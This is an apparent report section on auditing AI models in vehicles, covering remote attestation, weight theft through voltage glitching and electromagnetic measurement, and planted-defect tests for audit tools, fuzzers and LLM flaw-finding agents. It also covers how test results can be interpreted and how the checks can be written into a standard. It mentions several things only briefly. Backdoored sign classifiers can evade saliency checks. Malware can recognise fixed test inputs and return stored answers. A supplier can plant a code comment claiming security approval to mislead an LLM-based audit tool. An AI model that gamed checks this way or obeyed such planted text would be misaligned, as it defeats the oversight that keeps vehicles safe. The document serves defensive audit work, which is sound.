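### Remote attestation

If an attacker controls a car's operating system, it can send the tool the correct hash while running a different model. *Remote attestation* gives the tool stronger evidence by using a protected part of the chip that the operating system can't change.

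*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the method for a server, and the steps are much the same in a car:

1. The carmaker's server sends the car a new random number.
2. The protected part of the chip computes a hash of the software it has been set up to measure.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key that stays inside the chip.
4. The server checks the signature, confirms the number and compares the hash with the approved value.

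The random number stops a car from replaying an old report. The server still has to trust the chip maker, and the approved hash has to be correct.

Attestation covers only what the protected part measures. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring the main processor does not verify the attached accelerator, where the recogniser is likely to run. The integrator should therefore ask the chip maker which parts of the system the signed report includes, and make sure it covers the model file and the accelerator's software.

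The result also describes only what is installed, not what the computer does next. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a further step, *proof of execution*, in which the protected part confirms that a particular function ran on a particular input and produced a particular output. The tool could use this proof to verify that the approved model produced the answers to the reference inputs. Hardware attacks are another reason to check outputs as well as files. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reports that attackers can make chatbots give dangerous answers by attacking the hardware they run on. A file's hash could still match during such an attack if the stored file was unchanged.

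Checks must also be fast. Dafoe, Chen and Chen (2026) report in *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* that many of a car's smaller control computers have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds. They consider a full signature check at every start impractical, so they check a varying part of the software each time. If each check covered a random 5% of a file (an illustrative figure), the first check would probably catch a completely replaced model, but finding a change to a single spot with 95% confidence would take 59 checks. *AttestLLM* (2025) takes a similar approach for large language models, using protected hardware to pick random layers while the model is running and check them for a watermark.

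### Stealing a model from a car

Model weights in a vehicle computer are hard to protect from theft because an attacker can buy the computer and work on it for months. The stolen weights give the attacker white-box access to the model in every car of that type.

Attackers have already broken into such computers. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) bypassed all the boot protection on an Nvidia chip used in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system by briefly disturbing its supply voltage. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* describes a talk by researchers who used the same kind of attack to gain full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer. They could extract any code and user data, and the unique key the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla. Stealing such a key can weaken attestation if the server relies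 on it to recognise a genuine car.

Encrypted storage doesn't protect the weights once the chip has decrypted them for use. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights from two small Nvidia computers by measuring the electromagnetic signals they gave off during calculations. One was running a model with 8-bit weights. Nvidia advised preventing physical access, which a carmaker can't do after selling the car.

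Software can make the physical attack easier. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) describes how an attacker can work out a model's structure from the power readings that an operating system makes available, which reduces the number of physical measurements needed to find the weights. The tool can check that ordinary programs can't access those readings, but blocking access doesn't stop somebody with a probe.

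The car can refuse to decrypt the model until attestation shows its software is in an approved state. Oesch and colleagues consider this a useful role for protected hardware, but warn that it often has too little memory for a whole model. Designs that protect only some layers can fail if the attacker has the public model that the private one was built from, as with the sign recogniser. Countermeasures against electromagnetic measurement use substantial chip resources. In one set of designs that Oesch and colleagues cite, the combined burden on chip area and speed was about five times that of an unprotected circuit.

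Another option is to give cars slightly different models, so that a sticker designed using a stolen copy of one model works less well on the others. Oesch and colleagues note that attacks often transfer between separately trained models, and that nobody yet knows how much this would protect a fleet. Auditors would also have to test each variant separately.

A tool can report that storage is encrypted, ports are locked and keys are in protected hardware, but these findings don't prove that theft is impossible. To test that, a laboratory has to attack the computer and state the resources it used, including time, equipment, and the number of measurements and computers.

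### The tool as a target

The complete tool can read weights, install software and send vehicle messages, so an attacker who takes it over can do all three. Dafoe and colleagues list diagnostic tools among the ways attackers could reach a car's network and install malicious firmware.

The integrator should split the tool into three programs. The one in customers' cars can compute hashes, run approved reference inputs and read logs, but can't change files or send control messages. The one that sends bad packages runs only on a test bench and has no keys that work on customers' cars. The third, on the carmaker's server, compares results with the approved list and signs the final report. None of them should be able to edit that list, because an attacker who compromised one could then approve a malicious model and get a clean report.

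The car's program should send hashes and answers to the server, but never the weights. It should accept only signed requests, each valid for one car and a short period. The server should choose different reference inputs each time, because malicious software could store the right answers to a fixed set and return them whenever it recognised a test input.

### Existing tools

Published tools cover parts of this list, but none of those below covers all of it.

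| Tool | What it verifies | Evidence so far | What is missing here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rane's probe set | Whether conversion changed close decisions | 116 configurations of five models | Results from vehicle chips, tests for hidden triggers |
| The framework of Dafoe and colleagues | Whether malware has changed a control computer's firmware | Prototype on real hardware | Comparison of model outputs |
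| *AttestLLM* | Whether a language model's layers carry the right watermark | Language models with billions of weights | Any model whose supplier hasn't added the watermark |
| VicOne's attack simulator | How a vehicle network handles malicious messages | The maker's description of six built-in scenarios | Checks of AI models |

The model-file scanners and signature checkers that an auditor uses on a delivery can also run in the build pipeline. Shin has released the measurement scripts, which an integrator could adapt to compare chips. Most of the remaining work is connecting these tools to one approved list and one report, and writing the installation tests, which depend on the carmaker's update system.

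In the framework by Dafoe and colleagues, a control computer that finds altered firmware restores the previous version. The car's main computer chooses a safe moment to restart the control computer, because restarting a brake controller in traffic could cause a crash. Similarly, a tool that finds the wrong sign recogniser during a drive should disconnect the speed limiter from the recogniser, tell the driver and wait until the car is parked before replacing the model.

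### What still needs a person

A tool can count six changed stop signs, but a person has to decide beforehand that stop signs need a stricter limit than parking signs. A person also has to approve the list of models, judge whether an attacker can reach a library flaw, and investigate alarms that have an innocent explanation. If engineers dismiss the same false alarm every day, they may miss a real one, so the integrator should require a written reason and an expiry date for each exception.

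A tool in the car can send test messages to the bigger language model on the supplier's servers, but it can't hash the model's weights. The supplier would have to run its own attestation and let the integrator's server check the results.

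## Measuring whether an automated audit tool works

When an audit tool reports no problems, either the vehicle is sound or the tool missed a defect. To measure how often the tool misses defects, an integrator can plant known defects in a test vehicle or on a hardware bench and count how many the tool reports.

### Four measurements

The *detection rate* is the share of planted defects that the tool reports. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it flags. *Coverage* is the share of intended checks that the tool completes, and *repeatability* is the share of results that stay the same when the tool runs again on an unchanged vehicle.

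One good score means little without the others. A tool that flags every file has a detection rate of 100%, and a tool that never flags anything is perfectly repeatable. Some tool makers instead report *precision*, the share of alarms that are real. As with the backdoor detectors, precision depends on how common defects are, so a tool will score better in a test with many planted defects than on ordinary cars.

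### Planting the defects

The people who plant the defects should be independent of the tool's maker. For the sign recogniser, they might change one weight, install a genuine but outdated version, or convert the model with calibration pictures that contain no red signs. For the cabin assistant, they might let a function call bypass the code that checks whether the car is parked. The bench also needs sound set-ups, because false alarms can occur only on those. If the tool raised no alarm on 59 sound set-ups, the zero-failure formula would support a false-alarm rate below 5%.

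The tool's maker may need to see some defects in advance to adapt the tool to the vehicle, but the rest should stay secret and change each round, as with the stickers for the sign recogniser. Before the test, the planting team writes down every defect and what counts as finding it, and gives both sides a hash of the list so nobody can change it later without being detected.

Changes left over from one test can distort the results of the next. *AutoGuardX* (2025), an evaluation of a protection system for connected cars, ran 12 scenarios on each of 12 vehicles and restored the factory settings before every test.

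Records of real flaws can guide the choice of which defects to plant. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, confirmed 649 flaws on real vehicles. Faulty authorisation, which lets people do things without permission, accounted for 36.4%. Thirteen types of flaw were missing from the published classifications the researchers had combined, so a team that plants only defects from those classifications would leave them out. For defects in vehicle networks, Weiss and Pukrop (2026) point to the code that reassembles long messages from short ones, and to diagnostic services that can read memory or install software.

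### 57 defects out of 60

Suppose the tool finds 57 of 60 planted defects, a detection rate of 95%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 86% to 99%. If the true rate were 86%, the tool would find 57 or more defects only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99%, the tool would find 57 or fewer about as often.

The overall detection rate can hide important differences between groups of defects. Suppose the maker knew 20 of the 60 defects in advance and the tool found all of them. It then found 37 of the 40 secret ones, or 92.5%, with an interval of about 80% to 98%. The rate for secret defects is the better estimate because the maker can tune the tool to defects it knows about. If the 60 defects included ten of each of six types, and all three misses were conversion faults, the tool found seven of the ten conversion faults. The interval for that rate is about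 35% to 93%, too wide to support a claim that the tool detects them reliably.

The result gives no detection rate for types of flaw that nobody planted. If none of the 60 was a backdoor that works only after compilation, the tool could miss every such backdoor and still score 57. As with the limit from a black-box test, the interval applies only to cases similar to those tested.

In the data of Wang and colleagues, 37.8% of the flaws were in the carmakers' cloud platforms. A tool that examines only the vehicle and finds 95% of the flaws there would find only about 59% of all the flaws in a similar collection. The share outside the vehicle may be growing. Researchers compared 413 automotive flaws reported between 2022 and 2024 with those of the previous decade and found a shift from the car's own computers to apps and cloud services, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Your car's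 weakest spot may not be in the car*.

An integrator can learn a little about how well the tool detects types of defect its maker didn't plan for by keeping one type secret from the maker and testing the tool on it. The integrator can also keep a list of real defects found by other means and check whether the tool would have reported them.

### What raw counts show

Many researchers run tools on real software and count the problems the tools list. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Haque, Erfan and colleagues did this with three open-source driving systems: Apollo and Autoware, which are for highly automated cars, and openpilot, which provides driver assistance.

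The researchers used *static analysers*, which examine code without running it: Flawfinder for C and C++, Bandit for Python, and Semgrep for many languages. They also searched third-party libraries for known flaws with Semgrep, and repeated that search with Microsoft's tool for listing software components and the Grype scanner.

| Count | Apollo | Autoware Core | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ files analysed | 1,957 | 605 | 432 |
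| C/C++ files listed as vulnerable | 424 | 25 | 227 |
| Flawfinder findings | 604 | 26 | 310 |
| Python files analysed | 314 | 25 | 481 |
| Python files listed as vulnerable | 121 | 9 | 1,179 |
| Bandit findings | 121 | 9 | 1,179 |
| Semgrep findings in code | 71 | 7 | 57 |
| Libraries that Semgrep scanned | 1,515 | 0 | 314 |
| Semgrep findings in libraries | 91 | 0 | 1 |
| Grype findings in libraries | 84 | 0 | 3 |

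The study lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot but analysed only 481. It also reports 1,179 findings, and the two figures match for the other projects' Python code too. The "vulnerable files" figures for Python therefore appear to count findings, which average about 2.5 per analysed file in openpilot.

Two analysers, Flawfinder and Bandit, together list 1,489 findings for openpilot and 725 for Apollo, but a third, Semgrep, lists more for Apollo. Semgrep's most frequent finding was command injection, where an attacker's input can run as a system command. Most of Bandit's findings in openpilot concern poor handling of unexpected conditions, a type absent from Semgrep's ten most frequent. Many of these Bandit findings may be harmless, because Bandit includes ordinary "assert" statements in this group, and programmers use those constantly in test code.

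The tools also rated severity differently. Semgrep rated 15 of Apollo's library flaws critical, and Grype rated 10. Semgrep found no library flaws in Autoware because it scanned none of its libraries, so that result is not evidence that the libraries are sound.

The counts also do not measure risk. Grype's results include an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. The estimate was 93.5% for a flaw in ejs, a web-page package in Apollo, and 1.0% for openpilot's only high-severity library flaw, yet each adds one to its project's total. A flaw in another Apollo package appears three times because the project contains three versions of that package. An auditor would still have to find out whether ejs is installed in the car and whether an attacker can reach it.

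Haque and colleagues caution that their results may include false alarms and omit real flaws. Without a list of the flaws actually present, nobody can calculate a detection rate from these counts. Autoware's seven Semgrep findings could mean that its code is good, that it has less code, or that Semgrep missed many flaws.

### Fuzzers and wireless tests

*Fuzzing* means sending a system many altered inputs and watching for failures. *Structure-Aware, Diagnosis-Guided ECU Firmware Fuzzing* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an airbag controller, a front camera and a front radar for 24 hours each. The tool, EcuFuzz, sent messages over the vehicle network and over the links between chips inside each unit. It tried about 40,000 inputs per unit and used the unit's diagnostic codes to choose later inputs.

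After automatic filtering, 101 diagnostic codes and 14 software exceptions remained. The supplier's technicians examined them by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown faults, seven of them in the airbag controller. In one fault, emergency braking failed to trigger when the camera's detection chip reported an object type that the next chip didn't recognise, which is relevant to any third-party object detector.

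Three older fuzzers found no faults in the airbag controller with a similar number of inputs. They sent messages only over the vehicle network, so they never reached much of the code. An integrator using one of them would have received a report of no faults for a controller that had at least seven. However, the EcuFuzz team adapted the older tools itself, and nobody knows how many faults EcuFuzz missed.

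In *Bluetooth Security Testing with BlueToolkit*, Zubkov, Sacchetti and colleagues (2025) ran 891 automated tests on 22 cars from 14 manufacturers. Testing a car usually took about two hours, or three if someone had to carry the key out of range to reset a crashed system. They reported 128 vulnerabilities, but 61 were reconnaissance results, such as learning that a car supports a certain kind of Bluetooth. The other 67 were flaws in design or implementation.

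Other fuzzers target software around the vehicle or its driving functions. *EVSEFuzz* (Gumaste, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found several flaws in charging-station software, two of which were listed in the public vulnerability catalogue. *FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025) combined several fuzzers and found flaws in Autoware. These results show that the tools can find flaws, but not what share of the flaws they detect.

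### AI agents that search for flaws

In *CyberLLM*, Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026) wrote nine pieces of vehicle software with 47 planted flaws and two clean files for comparison. Fixed rules found 16 flaws, or 34%. Adding a language model, GPT-4o, raised this to about 33, or 70%, with an exact confidence interval of roughly 55% to 83%. Newer models may well do better.

The reported precision of 100% is much weaker evidence. The researchers counted false alarms only in the two clean files, and finding none there is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78% per file. They didn't count extra findings in the nine flawed pieces as errors. They counted a finding as correct if it was within three lines of a planted flaw, even if it named the wrong kind of flaw.

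The researchers also improved the tool while measuring it on this benchmark. An early version found 25.5% of the flaws, a later one found 55.3%, and the final version found about 70%. Some of that gain may not carry over to other code.

Outside the car industry, AI systems have found flaws in much larger programs. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one system found 77% of the planted flaws without human help, as well as some that nobody had planted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used one agent workflow to find flaws in targets including operating systems, device firmware and web applications. In *From AI Agents to RCE*, Lair (2026) describes how a human researcher guided agents to find flaws in a remote-desktop program and checked their findings.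 Combined, the flaws let an attacker run code.

The study by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of the time and money needed for people to find flaws in cars. Most of the flaws it covers came from eight competitions in which teams attacked 48 cars without internal documentation. Collecting and analysing the reports took 98 person-months, or about three working days per confirmed flaw. Car rental cost about $51,000 and rewards more than $340,000. Human findings also need checking, since 241 of the 890 reports turned out to be duplicates, out of scope or impossible to confirm.

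### Clean reports and changing tools

In the Bluetooth study, the only car with no positive results was a Skoda Enyaq, which had undergone just 30 of the 44 tests because the researchers hadn't yet built the others. A carmaker that saw only the number of positive results could conclude that this was the safest of the 22 cars. Listing the skipped tests in the signed report prevents this mistake.

People also stop looking for problems when a tool keeps reporting none. One remedy is to keep a planted defect in the routine bench tests and change it every week. If the tool doesn't report that defect, the integrator rejects the whole run.

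An update can change a tool's results even if its overall score stays the same. A new version might again find 57 of 60 defects but miss three that the old version found. Before switching, the integrator should run both versions on the same bench and compare the results defect by defect. It should use the same copy of the vulnerability database for both, or new entries could look like an improvement in the tool.

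Tools built on language models can give different results from run to run, even without an update. Petrovic and colleagues report that their tool's detection rate changed by a few percentage points between runs. Suppose a tool finds a particular flaw in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent. In a set of five runs, the chance that all five will find the flaw is only 17%. The chance that at least one will find it is 99.8%, so repeated runs help, but they also add false alarms.

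### Approval evidence that nobody has reviewed

Roberts and colleagues explain that Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to show that its test procedures are adequate. A tool's report alone can't show this, so the carmaker also needs evidence of how well the tool works, such as results from tests with planted defects.

The case for accepting reports without human review is strongest for repetitive checks. *Approaching the Automation of Cyber Security Testing of Connected Vehicles* (2019) argued that automation could take over repeated, similar tests and meet the demand for faster and cheaper testing. A program can compare thousands of hashes without a mistake, so having a person repeat the comparison by eye only adds delay. If each update had to wait for a reviewer, urgent fixes would reach cars later.

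Other checks need judgement. Technicians had to work through 115 codes and exceptions to identify the nine faults that EcuFuzz found. A supplier could also try to deceive a tool that uses a language model, for example by adding a code comment that says a security team has already approved the function below. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) predicts that AI agents will bring another leap in finding flaws, but says that human expertise has so far been decisive in complex software. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 85% of survey respondents would keep people involved in penetration testing (trying to break into a system) even if it could be fully automated. People who do this work have a stake in that answer, so the survey is weak evidence that their involvement improves results.

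An authority could reasonably accept a tool's passes without human review for hashes, signatures and the refusal of outdated packages, if the same version of the tool has passed a test with secret defects. A failure in one of these checks can also block a release automatically, since a mistaken block usually causes only a delay. For backdoor searches, reachable library flaws and changed model outputs, a person should review every alarm and repeat a random sample of the passes by hand. The reviewer should choose that sample after the tool has finished, so nobody can prepare the sampled items in advance.

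## Turning the checks into a written standard

Two auditors can run the same tests on the sign recogniser and still disagree about whether it passed. They are more likely to agree if a written requirement settles the details before they start. Most existing requirements for AI models leave those details open, but an integrator can fill them in without waiting for a new law.

### The six parts of a clause

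*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a review of 74 papers and a survey of 128 practitioners to determine what an audit of an AI system's robustness should cover. The researchers drew 43 requirements from the papers and added one on external components and supply chains in response to the practitioners' comments. They say a claim about robustness has to identify what is being assessed, how it should behave, under what conditions, and the criterion for acceptance. A clause in a standard also needs to specify the evidence and who has to produce it.

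ETSI's standard requires developers and system operators to repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use. ETSI's guide to the provisions recommends building a reusable set of evaluations, but in its example of a company that makes a chatbot, the company can consult other people's evaluations instead of running its own. The guide suggests deadlines for fixing flaws in third-party software, such as 48 hours for critical ones, but it doesn't suggest a pass mark for models.

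The table turns the provision into a clause for the sign recogniser. All the thresholds are illustrative. A *new error* is a picture that the audited model reads correctly but the converted model misreads. *Priority sign types* are those where a misreading could cause a crash.

| Part | ETSI's provision | Vehicle clause |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Released models | The converted model, identified by its hash, on the production computer with the production camera software |
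| Action | Re-run evaluations | Compare it with the audited model on reference pictures, then drive past altered signs on a closed track |
| Conditions | Open | 773 pictures of each priority sign type; 59 separate passes at 80 km/h, a third of them at night, with stickers that the auditor chooses and that cover at most 10% of the sign |
| Evidence | Open | Raw outputs, hashes, tool versions and a video of every pass |
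| Pass rule | Open | At most three new errors for each priority sign type, and no pass in which the car displays a wrong limit |
| Responsible party | Developers and system operators | The integrator runs the tests before each release; the supplier provides the audited model's recorded outputs |

A written standard needs to define carefully what each clause applies to. The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* points out that the proposed Act's cybersecurity requirement applied to a whole AI system and not directly to the models inside it. A supplier could read a clause about "the system" in the same way and conclude that it did not cover the supplier's model.

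By the earlier formula, 59 passes without a wrong limit put the attack success rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Three new errors in 773 pictures support a rate below 1%, as would none in 299, but allowing no errors rejects too many good models. If conversion causes a new error on 0.1% of pictures, the chance of seeing none in 299 is about 74%, so a model tested on ten priority sign types would have only about a 5% chance of passing on all ten. Allowing three errors in 773 pictures for each type raises that chance to about 92%.

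A rule of no new errors still makes sense for a small reference set, where a failure leads to an investigation rather than immediate rejection. Under either rule, the integrator should explain every new error in writing, because even three errors could share a trigger.

### A trial on a sign classifier

When a clause leaves its conditions open, the tester has to choose them, as Alagarswamy and colleagues did with their 50 requirements. Their project brought together Germany's cyber-security agency (the BSI), the car-parts maker ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. The team compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic-sign display for the first trial because it was simple to build and easy to attack. They then trained a standard image classifier on a public dataset of 43 German sign types. For each requirement, they chose and justified any parameters, described the procedure,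 and gave a pass or fail.

One requirement is that the auditor compare performance with an "allowed worst-case error", but the term isn't defined. The researchers chose to require accuracy above 90% in heavy rain. On 2,580 pictures with simulated rain, the classifier scored about 79% and failed. Under a digital attack, which they then used as the worst case, the classifier scored about 21% and failed again. An auditor who required 75% in heavy rain would have passed the classifier. The researchers say that their 90% is only an example and that domain experts would have to justify a real figure.

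A second auditor would also find the attack hard to repeat, because the researchers set its size at 0.3 but don't give the scale of the pixel values or the number of steps. If the values run from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by 30% of its range, about ten times the faint changes that testers often allow.

The classifier met two other requirements. For the first, the documentation and code showed that the researchers had split the pictures into separate training, evaluation and test sets. For the second, they used a tool that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence the answer. In 60 pictures of each sign type, they found the highlights in the centre, where the sign is. This second result is weak evidence of security, because a backdoored classifier could produce the same highlights on pictures without the trigger.

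The trial covered three requirements and took place entirely on a computer. The researchers wanted to continue with real hardware and commercial systems, and B2B Cyber Security reports that a follow-up project was to develop concrete test criteria. A BSI official had predicted the need for such work, saying that "testing standards cannot be developed on paper", according to eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*. In France, PRISSMA, a three-year project on autonomous mobility, ended in 2024. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, its final report on the subject by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, also treats tests and audits together.

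### Requirements for the company and for the model

A process requirement governs how a company works, for example by making the supplier check a sample of the labels it buys. A product requirement governs the component. It might set the share of stop signs that the recogniser has to read at night. Assessors can also examine management systems, organisations or people, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* explains.

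The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) consists mainly of process checks. The auditor obtains a list of the company's models, compares it with training logs to find any missing models, and inspects a sample. The auditor also checks that the company scans model files at every hand-over and analyses the attacks each model faces. The guidelines set no pass marks for a model's behaviour. They require the auditor to judge, for instance, whether the company scans often enough for its appetite for risk, and two competent auditors could easily disagree.

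The BSI has drafted a broader audit framework. *A5* (2026), a summary by the security consultancy usd, reports that the agency invited comments until the end of August and that the first criteria apply to any AI technology or use. Because these criteria are so general, they can't include a limit for misread stop signs.

Process requirements cover things that nobody can measure in a finished model, such as who could edit the training images, and one audit can serve many components. However, a careful supplier can still deliver a model with a backdoor. Product requirements apply to the model that will go in the car, but they cover only tested behaviour, and a model may fail a test so late that retraining it delays the car.

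A vehicle standard needs product clauses for whatever an auditor can measure, and process clauses for data records, access to the build system and the reporting of flaws. Each process clause should also require the supplier to show a specific record from the delivery under audit. An auditor learns more from the record of the label check for these 400,000 pictures than from a written procedure.

The standard must then require either fixed thresholds or a safety and security argument, in which the integrator makes a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The integrator might claim that an altered sign won't make the car slow down dangerously, and support this with track results, a comparison with the map and a test of the driver's confirmation button.

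Thresholds are quick to check. Suppliers know in advance what their models have to achieve, and a failure is hard to explain away a week before launch. But one number can't suit every car. An attack that works in 2% of passes may be tolerable if the recogniser only feeds a display, but unacceptable if the recogniser can trigger the brakes. A safety argument can take the rest of the vehicle into account, including attacks that no threshold covers. But it needs skilled reviewers, and good writing can hide an untested assumption, such as that the map is up to date.

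Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that no single procedure suits every AI system, which counts against a standard made only of thresholds. A standard would probably work best with a fixed minimum threshold for the few failures that matter most and an argument for everything else. While containing a problem, the integrator could use the argument to support a temporary exception, but not to lower the threshold.

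### Audit levels tied to risk

Every model component should go through the basic checks because they cost little. Beyond those, the level of testing should depend on the risk value of each threat, so an auditor can test one component thoroughly for altered signs and lightly for leakage. In the related field of quality management, *AI in QM* (2026), from the German car industry association VDA, starts the approval of AI by determining a risk class.

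| Level | Applies to | Evidence due | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Every component | Bill of materials, hashes and signatures, malicious-code scan, known library flaws, check of the installed model | Supplier and integrator |
| 1 | Threats with risk value 1 | Written argument | Supplier |
| 2 | Risk values 2 and 3 | Supplier's test results, with a sample repeated | Supplier, then integrator |
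| 3 | Risk values 4 and 5 | New tests of the converted model in the vehicle, with time to adapt the attacks | Independent auditor |

Under Breier and Hou's rule, a published attack on a comparable component moves a threat up one level. An untraceable base model should do the same for threats that concern the model's origin. Altered signs have a risk value of 4 and start at level 3. The backdoor and the hostile text message both have a risk value of 3 and start at level 2. Both move up to level 3, the backdoor because the recogniser's base model is untraceable and the text message because of the published attacks on Gemini. Leakage of the recogniser's training pictures stays at level 1.

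Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe two ways to audit a system that contains several models. The auditor can test each model alone before testing them together, or test the whole system and examine the individual models only if it fails. Testing the whole system first takes less work if it passes. For level 3, testing each model first is safer, because the supplier can still fix a model while the integrator is building the car.

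### The report, the findings and the release

Another auditor should be able to repeat the work from the report alone. Fernández Llorca and colleagues would include the reason for choosing each attack, its settings, how much change it was allowed to make, the model's accuracy with and without the attack, the sanity checks, and the vehicle parts involved in the test. In 2024 they knew of no comparable sanity checks for backdoor searches, so an auditor should report how many planted backdoors the same search found. The report should also list the hashes of the delivered and converted models, the auditor's level of access, and every check the auditor skipped.

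Grades help the integrator only if auditors assign them in the same way, so each grade needs its own test.

| Grade | When it applies | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Malicious code, a confirmed backdoor, a file that nobody can identify, or a failed level 3 test with severe impact | No release |
| Major | Any other failed level 3 test, or missing evidence for one | No release until somebody fixes or contains the problem and the auditor retests it |
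| Minor | Any other failed check | Release with a responsible person and a deadline |
| Observation | A weakness that breaks no clause | Release |

Suppose version 2.5.0 of the sign recogniser meets every clause except the one on altered signs (all figures are illustrative). In four of the 59 passes, a sticker on a 120 km/h sign makes the car display 30 km/h, and the speed limiter cuts the power each time. The attack success rate is about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. The impact rating in the threat assessment is major, not severe, so the auditor records a major finding.

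The supplier needs ten weeks to retrain the model. The integrator could wait or disconnect the limiter, but it chooses to add the map comparison suggested earlier, in which the driver has to confirm a suspiciously low reading. In 59 new passes the display is wrong five times, but the car never slows down.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the limiter received a false reading in only five passes. The auditor therefore bypasses the camera and sends the limiter 299 false readings on a test bench, at various vehicle speeds and mapped speed limits. The limiter acts on them only on roads where the map has no speed limit. The integrator changes the software to ask for confirmation there too, and the auditor repeats the 299 trials without a failure.

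The integrator can now release the car with conditions. The finding stays open because the display can still be wrong. A named manager is responsible for installing the retrained model within 16 weeks. If the deadline passes, the integrator disconnects the limiter by software update. The auditor tests the retrained model against new stickers. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines also call for retesting after a fix, under attack where applicable. A second carmaker could reuse the finding, but not the release decision if its limiter has no map comparison.

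The manager who signs the release has to read the evidence behind the grades. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* calls it "crucial" that customers analyse audit reports in depth themselves, and the same applies to a carmaker that buys a model.

### When to audit again

ETSI recommends new security tests after "major" updates. Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose repeating an audit after significant updates or advances in attack techniques, and the Cloud Security Alliance calls for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. Suppliers and integrators can disagree about what counts as major or significant. A standard can avoid most of that argument by listing specific changes and the checks each one requires.

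| Change | Example | Checks to repeat | Results that can stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Supplier adds a sign type | Origin, malicious code, backdoor search, all tests of behaviour | Audit of the supplier's processes |
| New conversion | 8-bit weights replace 16-bit ones | Reference inputs, search for triggers in the converted model, altered signs | Origin and training data |
| New runtime | Chip maker updates its library | Known flaws, reference inputs, running time; altered signs if any answer changes | Origin and training data |
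| New function | Recogniser starts to feed automatic braking | Threat ratings, then every test at a higher level | Origin and file checks |
| New attack class | Somebody publishes a method that no earlier test covered | Threat ratings, then a test of that method | All other results |

A changed hash reveals the first three changes. ETSI already requires the risks to be reviewed again after a configuration change. The comparison on reference inputs should always be against the audited model, not the previous release. Otherwise, five updates could each change 0.8% of answers and stay within a 1% limit, but together change up to 4%.

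New attack classes are harder to define, since researchers publish variations every week. An industry body could keep a list of them, and each integrator could have 30 days to state in writing whether a new entry affects its components. A new version number would be the trigger for the cabin assistant's bigger model. ETSI recommends that developers offer early access to new versions, which could let integrators finish their tests before those versions reach any car.

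Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes a method for monitoring measurable criteria throughout an AI system's life. This would work for hashes and reference inputs, which a tool can check every day, but not for track tests.

### Objections to a standard audit

Suppliers will tune their models to a published test. Euro NCAP announces its procedures in advance, and carmakers plan for the expected results during development. Fernández Llorca and colleagues would therefore keep audit tests secret, but it seems unfair to fail a supplier under a rule it has never seen. The standard can publish the rule, including the sticker's maximum size and the pass mark, while the auditor keeps the stickers secret. Secrecy helps less if auditors generate their stickers with the same few free attack libraries that suppliers use, so Level 3 includes time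 for specialists to adapt their attacks.

A checklist can also displace judgement. An auditor with 40 checks to complete and a fixed fee has little reason to follow up an odd result that fits none of them. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt its procedures, but that instruction is easy to ignore when time is short. A standard could reserve a fifth of the testing hours for work the auditor chooses and require the report to describe it. The auditor would also need the power to record a major finding for a serious problem that no clause mentions. Two auditors would agree less often about such findings, but that is worth accepting to catch problems the standard's writers didn't foresee.

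Cost is a serious objection for a firm as small as the recogniser's supplier. ETSI's guide adapts its examples to small organisations, for instance by letting a small team describe its risk assessments on an internal web page instead of adopting a formal framework. A small firm can reduce its paperwork this way, but its model still needs the full tests because it can cause the same crash as a large firm's. The integrator should pay for the vehicle tests, since it owns the car and has to run them on its converted model anyway. Several carmakers could also share one audit of the supplier's data and files.

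The last objection is that attackers develop new methods faster than committees can update a standard. ETSI published its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European standard that December, which is quick for a standard but slow compared with attack research. The formula behind the 59 passes will still hold in ten years, but a list of sticker attacks may be out of date within months, so the list belongs in a separate annex that a small group can revise without reopening the whole standard.

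### Regulation, standard or contract

A clause in a type-approval rule applies to every carmaker that sells in the countries concerned, and no supplier can negotiate it away. But such rules change slowly, so a weak threshold could stay in force long after attackers had learned to beat it. Regulation is therefore suited to lasting duties, and could require carmakers to identify each installed model, test it after conversion, keep the evidence and repeat the tests after specified changes.

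An international standard can specify the test methods, the minimum number of trials, the grades and the report format, so that laboratories in different countries could compare results. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard until a regulation or a customer requires it. According to eeNews Europe, the BSI's medium-term aim was a modular technical guideline that could contribute to the UN's work on vehicle rules.

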